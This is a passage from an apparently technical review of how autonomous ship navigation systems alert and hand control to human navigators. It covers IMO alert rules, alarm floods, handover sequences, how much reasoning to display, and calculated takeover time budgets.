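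The master can partly remedy this, since IMO says the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. Taken literally, this would make it hard for the master to sleep. A master whose cabin repeated every warning from every system would soon be as tired as the officer the arrangement was meant to relieve, and would have the same reasons to distrust the next call as an officer who gets many false ones. The sensible reading is that the master can always see every alert, but only alarms and unanswered calls sound in the cabin.

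The chapter gives examples of alerts that conventional ships do not need. Besides the loss of redundancy and the approach to an ODD limit, they include:

- entering a fallback state, or recognising the need to enter one
- being unable to enter a fallback state after leaving the operational envelope
- failures in the remote operations centre, such as a loss of power, communications, software or a task station.

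The most serious of these is being unable to enter the fallback state, because the ship is then in an unsafe state. IMO does not assign a priority to this or any of the others. The only rule that sets a priority is that abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship count as alarms. The designer has to apply the general BAM criteria to everything else, so the same problem could trigger a more urgent alert on one ship than on another.

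A ship cannot use a failed communication link to report that the link is down. The remote operations centre has to raise the alert when the ship's signals stop arriving, much as a watch alarm sounds when an officer is inactive. Anyone on board needs a separate alert from the ship's own equipment.

When one station shows alerts from several ships, the operator should be able to sort them by ship and pass the alerts of selected ships to another station. Sorting by ship makes it easier to see that several alerts are part of one developing emergency. It can also push another ship's alarm out of view, so a good display would keep each ship's most urgent alert visible.

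During an emergency alarm, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. They only have to be able to take control, so they may let the ANS keep steering. "Dedicated" presumably means that an operator who was following several ships must now hand the others to somebody else.

BAM may not be a good foundation for all this. The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA) represents the pilots who guide ships in and out of port, working on a different bridge for almost every job. IMPA (2026) reports that the IMO sub-committee developing an alert standard for engine control rooms rejected the present approach to bridge alerts, including the 2010 standard, and concluded that ships need a better one. The MASS Code therefore relies on principles that an IMO sub-committee has chosen not to adopt elsewhere. However, the Code refers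 to the standard "as may be amended", which allows for later improvements.

### Alarm floods and a blackout

An alert system is most likely to fail when many things go wrong at once. Alerts can then arrive faster than people can read and deal with them, which is called an alarm flood. ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems in the process industries, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

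A blackout can easily cause a flood of alarms, because one fault cuts the power to equipment all over the ship. Every pump, fan and control unit that stops may have its own alarm, even though the navigator has only one problem to understand. The cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost its power, propulsion and steering in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019. NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) estimates that the ship came within about a ship's length of running aground with 1,374 people on board. The blackout happened because all the diesel generators in operation had too little lubricating oil in their sumps while the ship was pitching and rolling.

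Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a cargo ship is making 12 knots under an ANS at night while an officer supervises on the bridge. A ferry is due to pass a mile astern in nine minutes. The generators stop, and the ship loses its engine and steering. Over the next three minutes, 60 pieces of equipment raise alerts, and the ship slows, so the ferry will pass closer astern. The predicted distance then falls below half a mile and the ANS raises a collision alarm, with six minutes left.

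The poor design gives every device its own buzzer, treats every alert as an alarm, and lists the alerts on screen in order of arrival, 20 to a page. The other design applies the BAM priorities strictly and reports the blackout as one situation.

| Moment | Poor design | Design that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails | Dozens of buzzers start together | One alarm sounds, with the message that the ship has lost engine and steering |
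| The next three minutes | The officer silences the buzzers, but they return within 30 seconds and others join them | The officer acknowledges the alarm and hears a few short warning sounds |
| The ferry becomes a danger | One more buzzer sounds, and line 61 appears on the fourth page | A continuous alarm sounds at the collision-avoidance station, and its line flashes near the top of the central list |

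With the poor design, an officer who works down the list at three seconds per alert needs three minutes to reach the alert about the ferry, which is half the time left. The officer will more likely give up on the list and look out of the window, which might well be the better choice. With the other design, the officer hears one new alarm and knows where to go. The officer still can't steer, but can radio the ferry and ask it to keep clear.

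The rules help less than the table suggests if the designer applies them mechanically. Suppose 40 of the 60 alerts are engine warnings, which the central display combines into one line. Each new warning would still trigger the sound again, so the officer would hear a short sound every four and a half seconds for three minutes. If the designer had classed those 40 as alarms, the collision alarm would come after them, because the standard lists alerts of equal priority in order of occurrence and does not put a collision ahead of a stopped pump.

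To keep the bridge quiet, the alert system has to hold back alerts that merely follow from the blackout. IMO allows this by letting equipment use additional knowledge to process an alert before presenting it. But a fire in the main switchboard could cause a blackout and set off alerts that look like consequences of the blackout. A system that holds back too much will hide the fire from the navigator. It seems safest to hold back only alerts that a loss of power fully explains, and to present them if they persist once the power is back.

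An officer in a cabin or an operator ashore depends on still more equipment. The central alert system should have both main and emergency power, with an automatic changeover, and the speaker in the cabin and the link ashore need the same protection or the call will not arrive. The 2010 standard could also mislead them, because a central display that loses contact with a device shows a warning but removes that device's alerts from the active list. In a blackout, one failed network unit could therefore remove the collision alarm from the list while the ferry was still approaching. The collision-avoidance station would keep sounding, but only an officer on the bridge would hear it. A display for people away from the bridge should keep the last known alerts and mark them as out of date.

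## What the navigator must be told, and in what order

An alert can bring a navigator to the controls, but it gives only a sentence or two about what is wrong. A navigator who has been asleep or busy with another ship needs to know much more before acting. On a conventional ship, another officer provides that information.

### What officers tell each other

An ordinary change of watch is usually unhurried. Before responsibility passes to the relief, the officer going off watch explains the traffic, passes on the master's orders and judges whether the relief is fit to take over, while the relief makes the required checks.

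The handover is more hurried when an officer calls the master to a dangerous encounter. The master arrives knowing little beyond what the officer said in the call, and may have to act before hearing the rest. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues study such calls as a guide to how people might take control from an autonomous ship.

Both procedures are conversations, and the first officer's part in them is easy to overlook. The master can ask whether the other ship has answered the radio, and the officer may notice that the master is looking at the wrong ship and point to the right one. On an empty bridge, nobody can answer the navigator's questions or correct such mistakes. The navigator has to learn about the last half hour from the ANS, whose designers have to decide in advance what it will display. If they leave something out, the navigator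 may not know to look for it.

### The B ZERO sequences

In the B ZERO project, Hochgeschurz and colleagues worked out how an officer would take the watch from an autonomous navigation system. They modelled an expected takeover, such as one before shallow water, on the ordinary change of watch, and an unexpected takeover on the call to the master.

They call the ANS the AutoOOW, short for autonomous officer of the watch. Its own display on the bridge combines the sensor data on a chart and adds hints about the collision regulations that apply. The officer carries a mobile device, the AutoLogbook, which keeps the ship's log, shows when and why the officer must come to the bridge, and lets the officer check on the ship from elsewhere on board. Both devices show whether the ship is within the ODD, whether the AutoOOW is navigating autonomously, and whether the officer is on the bridge.

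The two takeovers then run as follows.

| Step | Expected takeover | Unexpected takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The display gives the status of the ODD, the AutoOOW and the officer, the current situation and instructions for the crew | The display gives the same overview without the crew instructions |
| 2 | The officer confirms identity and fitness to take over | The officer confirms identity |
| 3 | The officer signs any changes in the master's orders | **The officer takes the watch** |
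| 4 | The display covers bridge equipment, engine, work in progress, hazardous work and anything that limits manoeuvring | The display covers bridge equipment, engine and anything that limits manoeuvring |
| 5 | The display shows the navigational situation and the traffic, with hints about the rules | The display adds the critical ship, nearby hazards, room to manoeuvre, weather, tide and currents |
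| 6 | The officer can search for more information | The AutoOOW recommends a manoeuvre |
| 7 | The officer completes checklists and log entries | The officer accepts the manoeuvre, changes it or steers by hand |
| 8 | **The officer takes the watch** | The display offers a review of the manoeuvre |

In an expected takeover, control passes last because the AutoOOW is still within its ODD and can keep navigating while the officer catches up. If it is in the middle of a manoeuvre, the officer waits for it to finish before taking over. In an unexpected takeover, the ship has already left the ODD and the officer may need to act at any moment, so control passes early and most of the paperwork comes after the danger is over. After taking the watch, the officer can still have the AutoOOW carry out the manoeuvre it recommends instead of steering manually.

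Most of the omissions are sensible, but two are questionable. One is the fitness check, which is left out even though the officer may have been asleep two minutes earlier. Hochgeschurz and colleagues had not settled how a machine could make this check even in the expected takeover. On conventional ships, it rests on one officer's impression of another. The other is the list of hazardous work, which matters because a hard turn could injure somebody working on deck. A line such as "two people on the foredeck" would take a second or so of the officer's time.

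The early transfer also makes the officer responsible before the display has shown details of the critical ship. This seems to conflict with the MASS Code's provision for ample time and sufficient information. To avoid this, the system could allow the officer to take control from step 3 onwards without requiring it.

The evidence behind the sequences is thin. Hochgeschurz and colleagues drafted flowcharts of the existing procedures from documents, including the watch checklist of the company that provided the test ship. They then interviewed four of the company's officers online. Each had at least 12 years' experience, and two had served as masters. The officers could correct the flowcharts during the interviews. In three workshops with the developers of the AutoOOW and the logbook, the researchers turned the corrected flowcharts into the new sequences, and the company checked these in a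 further workshop.

The researchers had planned to watch real handovers on board and in a simulator, but the pandemic prevented it. They acknowledge that their interviews may have missed some steps, because people often forget steps they perform from habit. They also did not determine whether the display would brief an officer as well as another officer does. No published tests seem to answer this, so the sequences are best read as a careful first design for one company's ships.

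### A sample message

Suppose a cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots on a clear night with nobody on the bridge. At 02:14 the ANS is tracking a ship that will cross from the right. It could normally handle this alone, but it has detected a small unidentified object on the path it would take to avoid the other ship. Its designers require it to call the officer in such cases. The last column of the example message below shows which part of situational awareness each line serves.

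| Line | Message | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take over. Ship crossing from starboard. Unidentified object in the water needed to avoid it. | Understanding |
| 2 | Now holding 000° at 12 knots. Will turn 40° to starboard at 02:18 unless you choose otherwise. | Perception, projection |
| 3 | Cargo ship 4.0 miles away, bearing 042°, heading west at 12 knots. | Perception |
| 4 | On present courses it crosses ahead. Closest approach 0.2 miles at 02:28. | Projection |
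| 5 | COLREG Rule 15 applies. The other ship is to starboard, so this ship must give way. | Understanding |
| 6 | Small object 2.7 miles away, bearing 029°. Possibly a buoy, not confirmed. | Perception, understanding |
| 7 | Deep water for 4 miles to starboard. Shoal 1 mile to port. | Perception |
| 8 | Visibility 8 miles, light wind, no current. | Perception |
| 9 | Engine and steering normal. Slowing to 6 knots takes 8 minutes. | Perception, projection |
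| 10 | Recommended: turn 40° to starboard at 02:18. Clears the ship by 1.2 miles but reaches the object at 02:28. | Projection |
| 11 | Alternative: slow to 6 knots now. Clears the ship by 1.1 miles and the object by 1.3 miles. | Projection |

The distances follow from the CPA formula, assuming the ship turns at once and slows at an even rate. The navigator has four minutes before the ship turns, and reading the message takes perhaps 50 seconds of that. The first two lines determine how long the navigator can spend on the others, so they belong at the top. A chart would show most of the positions faster than text, but not why the ANS called or what it will do if nobody answers.

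An officer who reaches the bridge can regain some perception of the situation by looking out of the window. Projection is harder, because the officer has to watch a distant ship's lights for a while to judge where it is going. The autonomous navigation system can help most with projection, since it has already been tracking the ship for some time.

Some lines of the message depend on others. If fog hid the ships from each other, Rule 19, on restricted visibility, would apply instead of Rule 15. Under Rule 19, neither ship has the right to hold its course and leave the other to give way. If the message named the wrong rule, the officer could misread everything after it.

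The options also get worse as the officer waits. If the officer doesn't start slowing down until 02:18, the ship will clear the other by about 0.7 miles instead of 1.1. The display therefore has to keep recalculating the options and should show which one will run out first.

Line 6 is the most important to get right because the models that Christensen and colleagues tested often mistook a person in the water for a buoy or clutter. It must give the ANS's guess and say that the guess is uncertain, because an officer who read only "buoy" would have no reason to look again.

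### Getting a remote operator back into the loop

A remote operator needs much the same information but cannot check it by looking outside. Porathe (2023) proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. It appears on the operator's main screen when a ship calls and shows only what the operator needs to understand the problem.

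In Porathe's example, a ship on the port bow should give way but might not. An icon shows that ship from the angle at which it would be seen from the bridge. A shrinking pie chart counts down to when the automation will turn away by itself. Another part of the screen shows daylight, wind, current, sea state and visibility. The display also gives the automation's analysis, for example that Rule 17 applies and the operator's ship should keep its course and speed. It offers alternative manoeuvres that the operator can choose with a click.

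Porathe uses the *Viking Sky*, whose generators shut down automatically as the ship approached a dangerous coast, to show why alternatives are useful. With Porathe's display, the crew could have deferred the shutdown while watching the oil pressure and temperatures. This might not have helped, because running a generator without enough oil can wreck it. But a damaged generator may be better than a grounded ship, and the crew could weigh those risks, whereas the automation protected only the machinery.

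How much an operator needs to be told depends on what they were doing beforehand. Porathe suggests giving the automation "operator readiness levels", which indicate how quickly each person can respond. An officer who has been following an encounter may be ready within seconds, while an operator who has been attending to another ship will more likely need minutes. Under the plans for MUNIN, an early research project on unmanned ships in which Porathe took part, one operator would watch six ships on the open ocean and fewer in difficult waters. Readiness levels could also determine what the message includes, since somebody who has watched the crossing ship for ten minutes needs to be told only about the unidentified object.

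Porathe also doubts that remote operators who rarely handle a ship could steer one entirely by hand. They might do better setting a heading and speed or dragging route points on a chart, with a joystick for emergencies. The controls should match the message, so that if the display lists a turn to 040° as an option, the operator can order that turn from the same screen.

These are design proposals without test results. As Porathe recognises, their main weakness is that the automation has to interpret the situation before it can select the right information. An ANS often calls the operator because it cannot interpret the situation. The radar picture and camera images therefore need to stay within easy reach, so that the operator can look for anything the automation has left out.

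Adding a camera view can change what an operator decides. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a simulator test in which an operator worked first from radar data alone and then with an added camera that had a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator thought a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. This is only one test, but it suggests that two navigators with the same range and speed data may act differently because one can see more.

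### How much of the reasoning to show

The message above contains facts, forecasts and a recommendation, but little about how the ANS arrived at them. A designer could show much more. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues define transparency as disclosing what a system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next.

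For the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what a supervisor needs to know, then developed displays in workshops with five navigators. The displays show the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs in layers, which a designer can switch on or off.

In the main test, described in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret the output of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. They found that more transparency improved situational awareness without adding to mental workload. In complex traffic, it also prevented a decline in the navigators' understanding of what the system was doing. But when the display showed the system's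 reasoning, the navigators took longer to grasp its decisions and plans. A supervisor with ten minutes to spare can accept that delay, but it may be too long for a navigator with two minutes, and the researchers advise care where time is short.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, also tested layers of this kind on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve every part of situational awareness, and participants tended towards passive decisions. A clear display of the system's planned actions may make it easier for navigators to let them happen without intervening.

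Evidence from outside shipping is also mixed. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, review experiments in which people judged a system's proposals. In some of them, transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports that transparency helped with automation of individual components, but not when the automation took over plant operations and carried out whole procedures. An ANS is closer to the second kind of automation, which is a reason for caution.

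On this evidence, an urgent message should always include what the ship is doing and what it will do next. The system can put its full reasoning behind a button for navigators who have time to read it.

### Should the system recommend a manoeuvre?

Both B ZERO and Porathe have the system recommend a manoeuvre, and the time this saves is a strong reason to do so. The ANS has tracked every ship in range and can test hundreds of courses and speeds against the free water before the navigator reaches the bridge. A navigator who has just arrived may need most of the available minutes to work out a safe turn from scratch.

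The argument against recommending a manoeuvre is that if the system called for help because it cannot interpret the scene, its recommendation depends on the same poor interpretation. The navigator may accept a wrong manoeuvre because it is on the screen and time is short, or may reject a right one because they distrust a system that has just asked for help. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which inform a person's own decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person towards a choice already made. A recommended manoeuvre is prescriptive, and it helps only if the navigator can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

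In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested how well psychology students could steer a ship on a screen to avoid another ship, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The students had eight seconds after the advice appeared to pause the scene and choose a turn.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Correct advice, out of 32 turns | 28 | 24 |
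| How often students followed correct advice | 72% | 75% |
| How often students followed wrong advice | 68% | 57% |

In the first experiment, the students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. On average, each student rejected about 7.8 correct recommendations (28 × 0.28) and followed about 2.7 wrong ones (4 × 0.68). That is more than ten poor decisions, compared with four for a student who always followed the advice. In the second experiment, students made about 10.5 poor decisions on average, compared with eight for always following the advice. In both experiments, rejecting good advice led to more poor decisions than accepting bad advice, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

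The participants were students playing a simplified game, and experienced navigators should be better at spotting a bad turn. But an aid that is right seven times in eight may also be better than a tired officer in the first minute on the bridge. The case for letting the navigator decide depends on the navigator's ability to catch the system's errors, and that ability needs testing.

Half the students in the second experiment also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. This made no significant difference, even though the aid was more reliable when it was more confident. An explanation given before the task seems to have worked better. In an earlier study, the aid ignored the collision regulations, and students followed its correct left turns, which went against those rules, only 48% of the time. When Pharmer and colleagues included the rules in the aid's calculation and told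 students so beforehand, they followed the correct left turns 61% of the time. These were separate studies, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the comparison suggests explaining how an ANS weighs safety, efficiency and the rules during training, so that the explanation takes no time during a handover.

Another approach is to explain a recommendation by comparing it with an alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built this into a system that gives every possible manoeuvre a set of costs, for such things as collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned course. The total cost of a manoeuvre *m* is

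φ(*m*) = *f*₁(*m*) + *f*₂(*m*) + … + *f*₇(*m*),

and the system proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain why it prefers that manoeuvre to an alternative, it finds the cost on which the proposal improves most and turns it into plain words, such as a greater passing distance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starboard turn in the sample message has a cost of 10 for collision risk and 9 for leaving the planned course and speed, while slowing down has costs of 14 and 8. The turn is proposed because its total cost is lower, 19 against 22. The explanation mentions that the turn passes farther from the other ship, but not that slowing down departs less from the plan. The method always leaves out such drawbacks, because it uses only the costs on which the proposal does better. The navigator therefore sees only the best argument for the proposal, although the best argument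 against it would be more useful in deciding whether to object.

Jose and colleagues tried the explanations on four experienced officers, who each judged four proposals and could pause and rewind the scene. The officers generally found the comparisons useful, especially when several ships were nearby, but they were less sure that they had enough information to decide. In a simple encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanation because the track on the chart was clear enough.

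The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same scene, where two ships were approaching head-on. Those officers understood the recommendation but wanted to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the rules, which the system could not do. A good message would show whether anyone has called the other ship, to remind officers that they have this option.

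Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, studied a situation closer to an actual handover. They asked 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers, to imagine being a master whom the watch officer had called too late. Respondents looked at charts of an encounter and wrote down what they would do. They seldom changed their plans after seeing an AI assistant's recommendation.

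The assistant was always right and most of the respondents' own answers were sound, so they had little reason to change them and were not necessarily being stubborn. The survey used still pictures and put nobody under time pressure. Respondents commented that an assistant could give young officers confidence, but they worried about faulty sensor data and officers who would stop thinking for themselves. Such attitudes are weak evidence of what people would do in a real incident. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, differences in students' stated trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in how often they followed the advice.

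Whether the ANS recommends a manoeuvre should probably depend on why it called the navigator. If it has lost a spare radar, its calculations may still be sound, and it should make a recommendation. If it cannot identify something, it should show the assumptions behind each option without recommending one. In either case it should present the facts first, as in B ZERO, so that the navigator has at least a moment to form a view.

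An ANS cannot be entirely neutral, however, because it has to do something if the navigator does not decide in time. In the sample message, the ship will turn towards the unidentified object at 02:18 unless the officer intervenes, even if the display does not recommend the turn. Slowing down at once would be a better default, because it keeps the ship clear of the object and the officer can still order the turn after taking a proper look.

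## How much time a handover takes and how much there is

The ANS in the sample message gave the officer four minutes before the ship would turn, and reading the message would take nearly a minute. Four minutes would probably be enough for an officer already on the bridge, but an officer asleep two decks below might arrive after the turn.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request until the navigator is in control and understands the situation well enough to act. It depends mainly on the navigator and on how the system alerts and briefs them. The time budget runs from the same request until the last moment when action can still prevent harm, and depends on the traffic, the water and the ship.

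### Where the minutes go

The navigator has to notice the call, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide on a manoeuvre and order it. The table gives illustrative guesses at how long each step might take in three arrangements.

| Part | Officer on the bridge | Officer asleep in a cabin | Remote operator busy with another ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the call | 5 s | 1 min | 15 s |
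| Reaching the controls | 5 s | 2 min | 5 s |
| Building a picture | 1 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Deciding and giving the order | 20 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 1 min 30 s | 6 min 30 s | 3 min 50 s |

If these guesses are roughly right, moving the officer's bed next to the bridge would cut the total handover time by less than a third, and a better briefing might save as much time.

The ship also needs time to respond once it has the order. Let *T* be the takeover time, *A* the time to decide and give the order, *S* the time the ship needs to respond, and *H* the time from the request until the harm would occur. The handover can succeed only if

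*T* + *A* + *S* ≤ *H*.

The time budget *B* already allows for the ship's response, because the last useful moment to act comes earlier on a sluggish ship. So *B* = *H* − *S*, and the condition becomes

*T* + *A* ≤ *B*.

A careful designer adds a margin *M* to the left-hand side for whatever the estimates have missed.

*S* also depends on what the navigator decides to do. The ship in the sample message needs eight minutes to slow to 6 knots, so the navigator usually has to start slowing down well before the last moment to turn. In open water the navigator can still turn when it is too late to slow down, but in a narrow channel with no room to turn, the budget ends at that point.

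### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose two ships are meeting head-on at 15 knots each, and the ANS on one of them needs its officer to deal with the encounter. The ships close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The designers have decided that the ship must start to turn by the time the two are 2 miles apart. If the ANS calls at a distance *d* in miles, the budget in minutes is

*B* = (*d* − 2) / 0.5.

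A call at 8 miles therefore leaves 12 minutes, and a call at 5 miles leaves 6. The next table compares an officer who needs 3 minutes, including the decision, with one who needs 10.

| Call at | Time budget | Officer who needs 3 minutes | Officer who needs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 miles | 12 min | Acts at 6.5 miles, with 9 minutes to spare | Acts at 3 miles, with 2 minutes to spare |
| 5 miles | 6 min | Acts at 3.5 miles, with 3 minutes to spare | Is ready as the ships meet, 4 minutes too late |

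The designer can also use the time an officer needs to take over to calculate the distance at which the ANS has to call. With a 2-minute margin, that distance is 4.5 miles for the quicker officer and 8 miles for the slower one.

The 2-mile limit is a judgment. For two ships at equal speed, the formula for CPA reduces to *d* sin(θ/2) if the other ship holds its course and one's own ship turns by an angle θ at a distance *d* without slowing down. A 60° turn at 2 miles gives a passing distance of 1 mile, and the same turn at 1 mile gives half a mile. The real distances are somewhat smaller because the formula assumes that the ship turns instantly. A designer who accepts half a mile instead of a mile adds two minutes to the calculated time budget but does not make the ship safer. Reviewers of a claimed time budget therefore need to know what passing distance it assumes.

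The ANS cannot always gain time by calling the officer earlier, because it has to detect the hazard first. Suppose it first detects a small, almost stationary boat at 3 miles and has to act by 1 mile. At 15 knots the ship covers those 2 miles in 8 minutes. That is just enough for the officer who needs six and a half minutes from the cabin, but too short for the officer who needs 10. The remaining options are to slow down or to keep the officer closer. At 10 knots the ship takes 12 minutes to cover the same distance, which is a good reason to slow down in waters with such boats before the ANS detects anything.

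### What masters remember

The closest evidence on handovers to an officer who is elsewhere on board comes from a questionnaire by Wróbel and colleagues at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland. They treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from its master's point of view, since it runs without the master until the watch officer calls. They developed the questions with experienced officers and invited participants through shipping companies and seafarers' associations. Forty-seven men with master's licences answered. Thirty-eight of them remembered being called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times each over a career.

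The masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. They also described their most recent emergency call and their most stressful one.

| Kind of call | Mean time until ready | Longest time given | Mean time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | 10 min | – |
| Routine calls | 6.1 min | 30 min | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | – | 10.3 min |
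| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 min | – | 8.1 min |

In the most stressful cases, the masters had about a fifth less time than in the most recent ones but took just as long to get ready. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the officer has no time to explain how urgent the matter is, so the master hurries and finds out on arrival. If so, a navigator can't make up for a late call by hurrying more, because they are already hurrying. Experience did not seem to help either, since its correlation with the declared times was practically zero.

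On average, then, the masters had about five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. But the averages don't show how often a master arrived too late, since a call with a budget of 2 minutes and another with 14 also average 8. Masters who did arrive too late may be less likely to remember it or to fill in a questionnaire about it. Nine of the 47 gave five minutes as their time in an emergency, and eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 miles in five minutes.

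The masters also rated what had helped them in their most stressful emergency. Thirty-seven answered.

| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover by the watch officer | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Messages and alarms from bridge equipment | 18 | 8 | 11 |

This may be the most important result for autonomous ships. A navigator arriving on an empty bridge has only the equipment's messages, which three masters in ten found ineffective. The people surveyed usually had a colleague's briefing as well, so a handover from an ANS could well take longer than the times they reported. But the alarms on their ships came from conventional equipment not designed to brief a newcomer, and a message like the sample above ought to work better.

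It is unclear whether the times include getting to the bridge. The results describe them as the time to reach the bridge and gain situational awareness, but the discussion says they exclude the master's trip there. The first reading seems more likely, given how the question is described. If the second is right, the time it takes to walk to the bridge has to be added.

Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The sample is tiny compared with the number of licensed masters in the world, only 37 people answered every question, and all of them were relying on memory. They seem to have forgotten some things, since nobody mentioned fire as a reason for a call until the questionnaire asked about the most stressful one. The comparison with an autonomous ship is also imperfect, because a competent officer was on the bridge and could keep the ship out of trouble until the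 master arrived. Three minutes is a reasonable first guess at an average, but it would be a mistake to design a ship around it.

### Seconds in a control room and seconds in a car

Takeover times in experiments tend to be much shorter, largely because the person starts in position. Wróbel and colleagues cite two studies that suggest about 20 seconds or more for somebody already in the control room. One of them, *Takeover time: Requirements for highly automated inland vessels* (2024), by Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen, presents first experimental results for vessels on rivers and canals. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, a simulator experiment, used similar windows of 20 and 60 seconds. The 20-second figure leaves out the time needed to reach the controls, so it is better treated as a minimum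 for a navigator close at hand than as a takeover time for a periodically unmanned bridge.

Even 20 seconds can be too long on inland waters. A vessel moving at 12 kilometres an hour travels about 67 metres in that time, which is more than the width of many canals. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, examined remote navigation on inland waterways for the Dutch government in 2025. It concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

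Researchers have studied takeovers far more thoroughly in cars than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases from the literature, in which the studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

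Adding a couple of minutes for the stairs to the car figures would not give a reliable estimate for ships, partly because of what the car figures measure. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which studies usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than a tenth of its travel. A navigator can turn a wheel without knowing where the other ships are going, so an equivalent measurement at sea would stop before the navigator had begun the hardest part, which is working that out.

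Drivers in these experiments are also much less removed from the task than the officer of a ship with a periodically unmanned bridge, who may have been away from the bridge for hours. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The drivers were busy with a memory task, but they were sitting at the wheel and the automation had been driving for only 30 to 60 seconds.

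The vehicles differ just as much. A car slows as soon as the driver brakes, and stopping is often safe. A large ship takes minutes to slow, and keeps drifting with the wind and current after it has stopped. A car's time budget would be useless to the two ships in the head-on example, which come about 108 metres closer in 7 seconds, less than the length of the *NCL Salten*. However, danger in open water usually develops slowly enough for an ANS to give the navigator minutes to take over.

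Some patterns from driving studies probably carry over to ships, even though the numbers don't. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers without another task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Navigators also have more to understand when more ships are nearby, and their own ship has less room to manoeuvre, so a takeover is likely to take longer when there is less time available for it.

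Takeovers are also generally slower but better when people have more time, according to Liang and colleagues. Similarly, the Gdynia masters gave twice as long for routine calls as for emergencies. A takeover time therefore depends on both the navigator and the time pressure. If a company's officers take 8 minutes in a test that allows 15, they might well manage in less. Officers who all take control within a 3-minute budget may have done so by assessing only part of the situation.

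Liang and colleagues take the gap between the manufacturers' reports and the rest of the literature as a sign that results from real cars and from simulators can differ substantially. Most early data on ship handovers will presumably come from simulators, so they may not match what happens at sea.

### Designing for the slow navigator

If a designer took 3 minutes as the average takeover time and gave every navigator exactly that, many handovers would fail. The average doesn't show how many people need longer. Liang and colleagues find that takeover times in cars are typically right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. The Gdynia answers also look right-skewed, with a mean of 2.9 minutes in emergencies and a maximum of 10.

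If takeover times followed a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed curve, with a median of 2.5 minutes and a mean of 3, about one navigator in a hundred would take more than 10 minutes. The curve is invented, but this result is not far from what the masters reported.

| Time budget | Share of handovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 min | 38% |
| 6 min | 7% |
| 12 min | 0.5% |

If the time budget equals the mean handover time, more than a third of handovers finish too late. Doubling the budget still leaves about one in 14 too late, which is hard to defend when the result may be a collision. Late handovers become rare only when the budget is four times the mean. For the ships meeting head-on, these budgets mean calling the navigator at 3.5, 5 and 8 miles.

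The time budget should suit the slowest navigator, even though most people will then get far more time than they need. The ship may be lost if an officer arrives five minutes late, whereas arriving five minutes early means only some lost sleep. Still, early calls often seem pointless afterwards and reduce trust in the system somewhat. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time but get worse once it is needlessly long.

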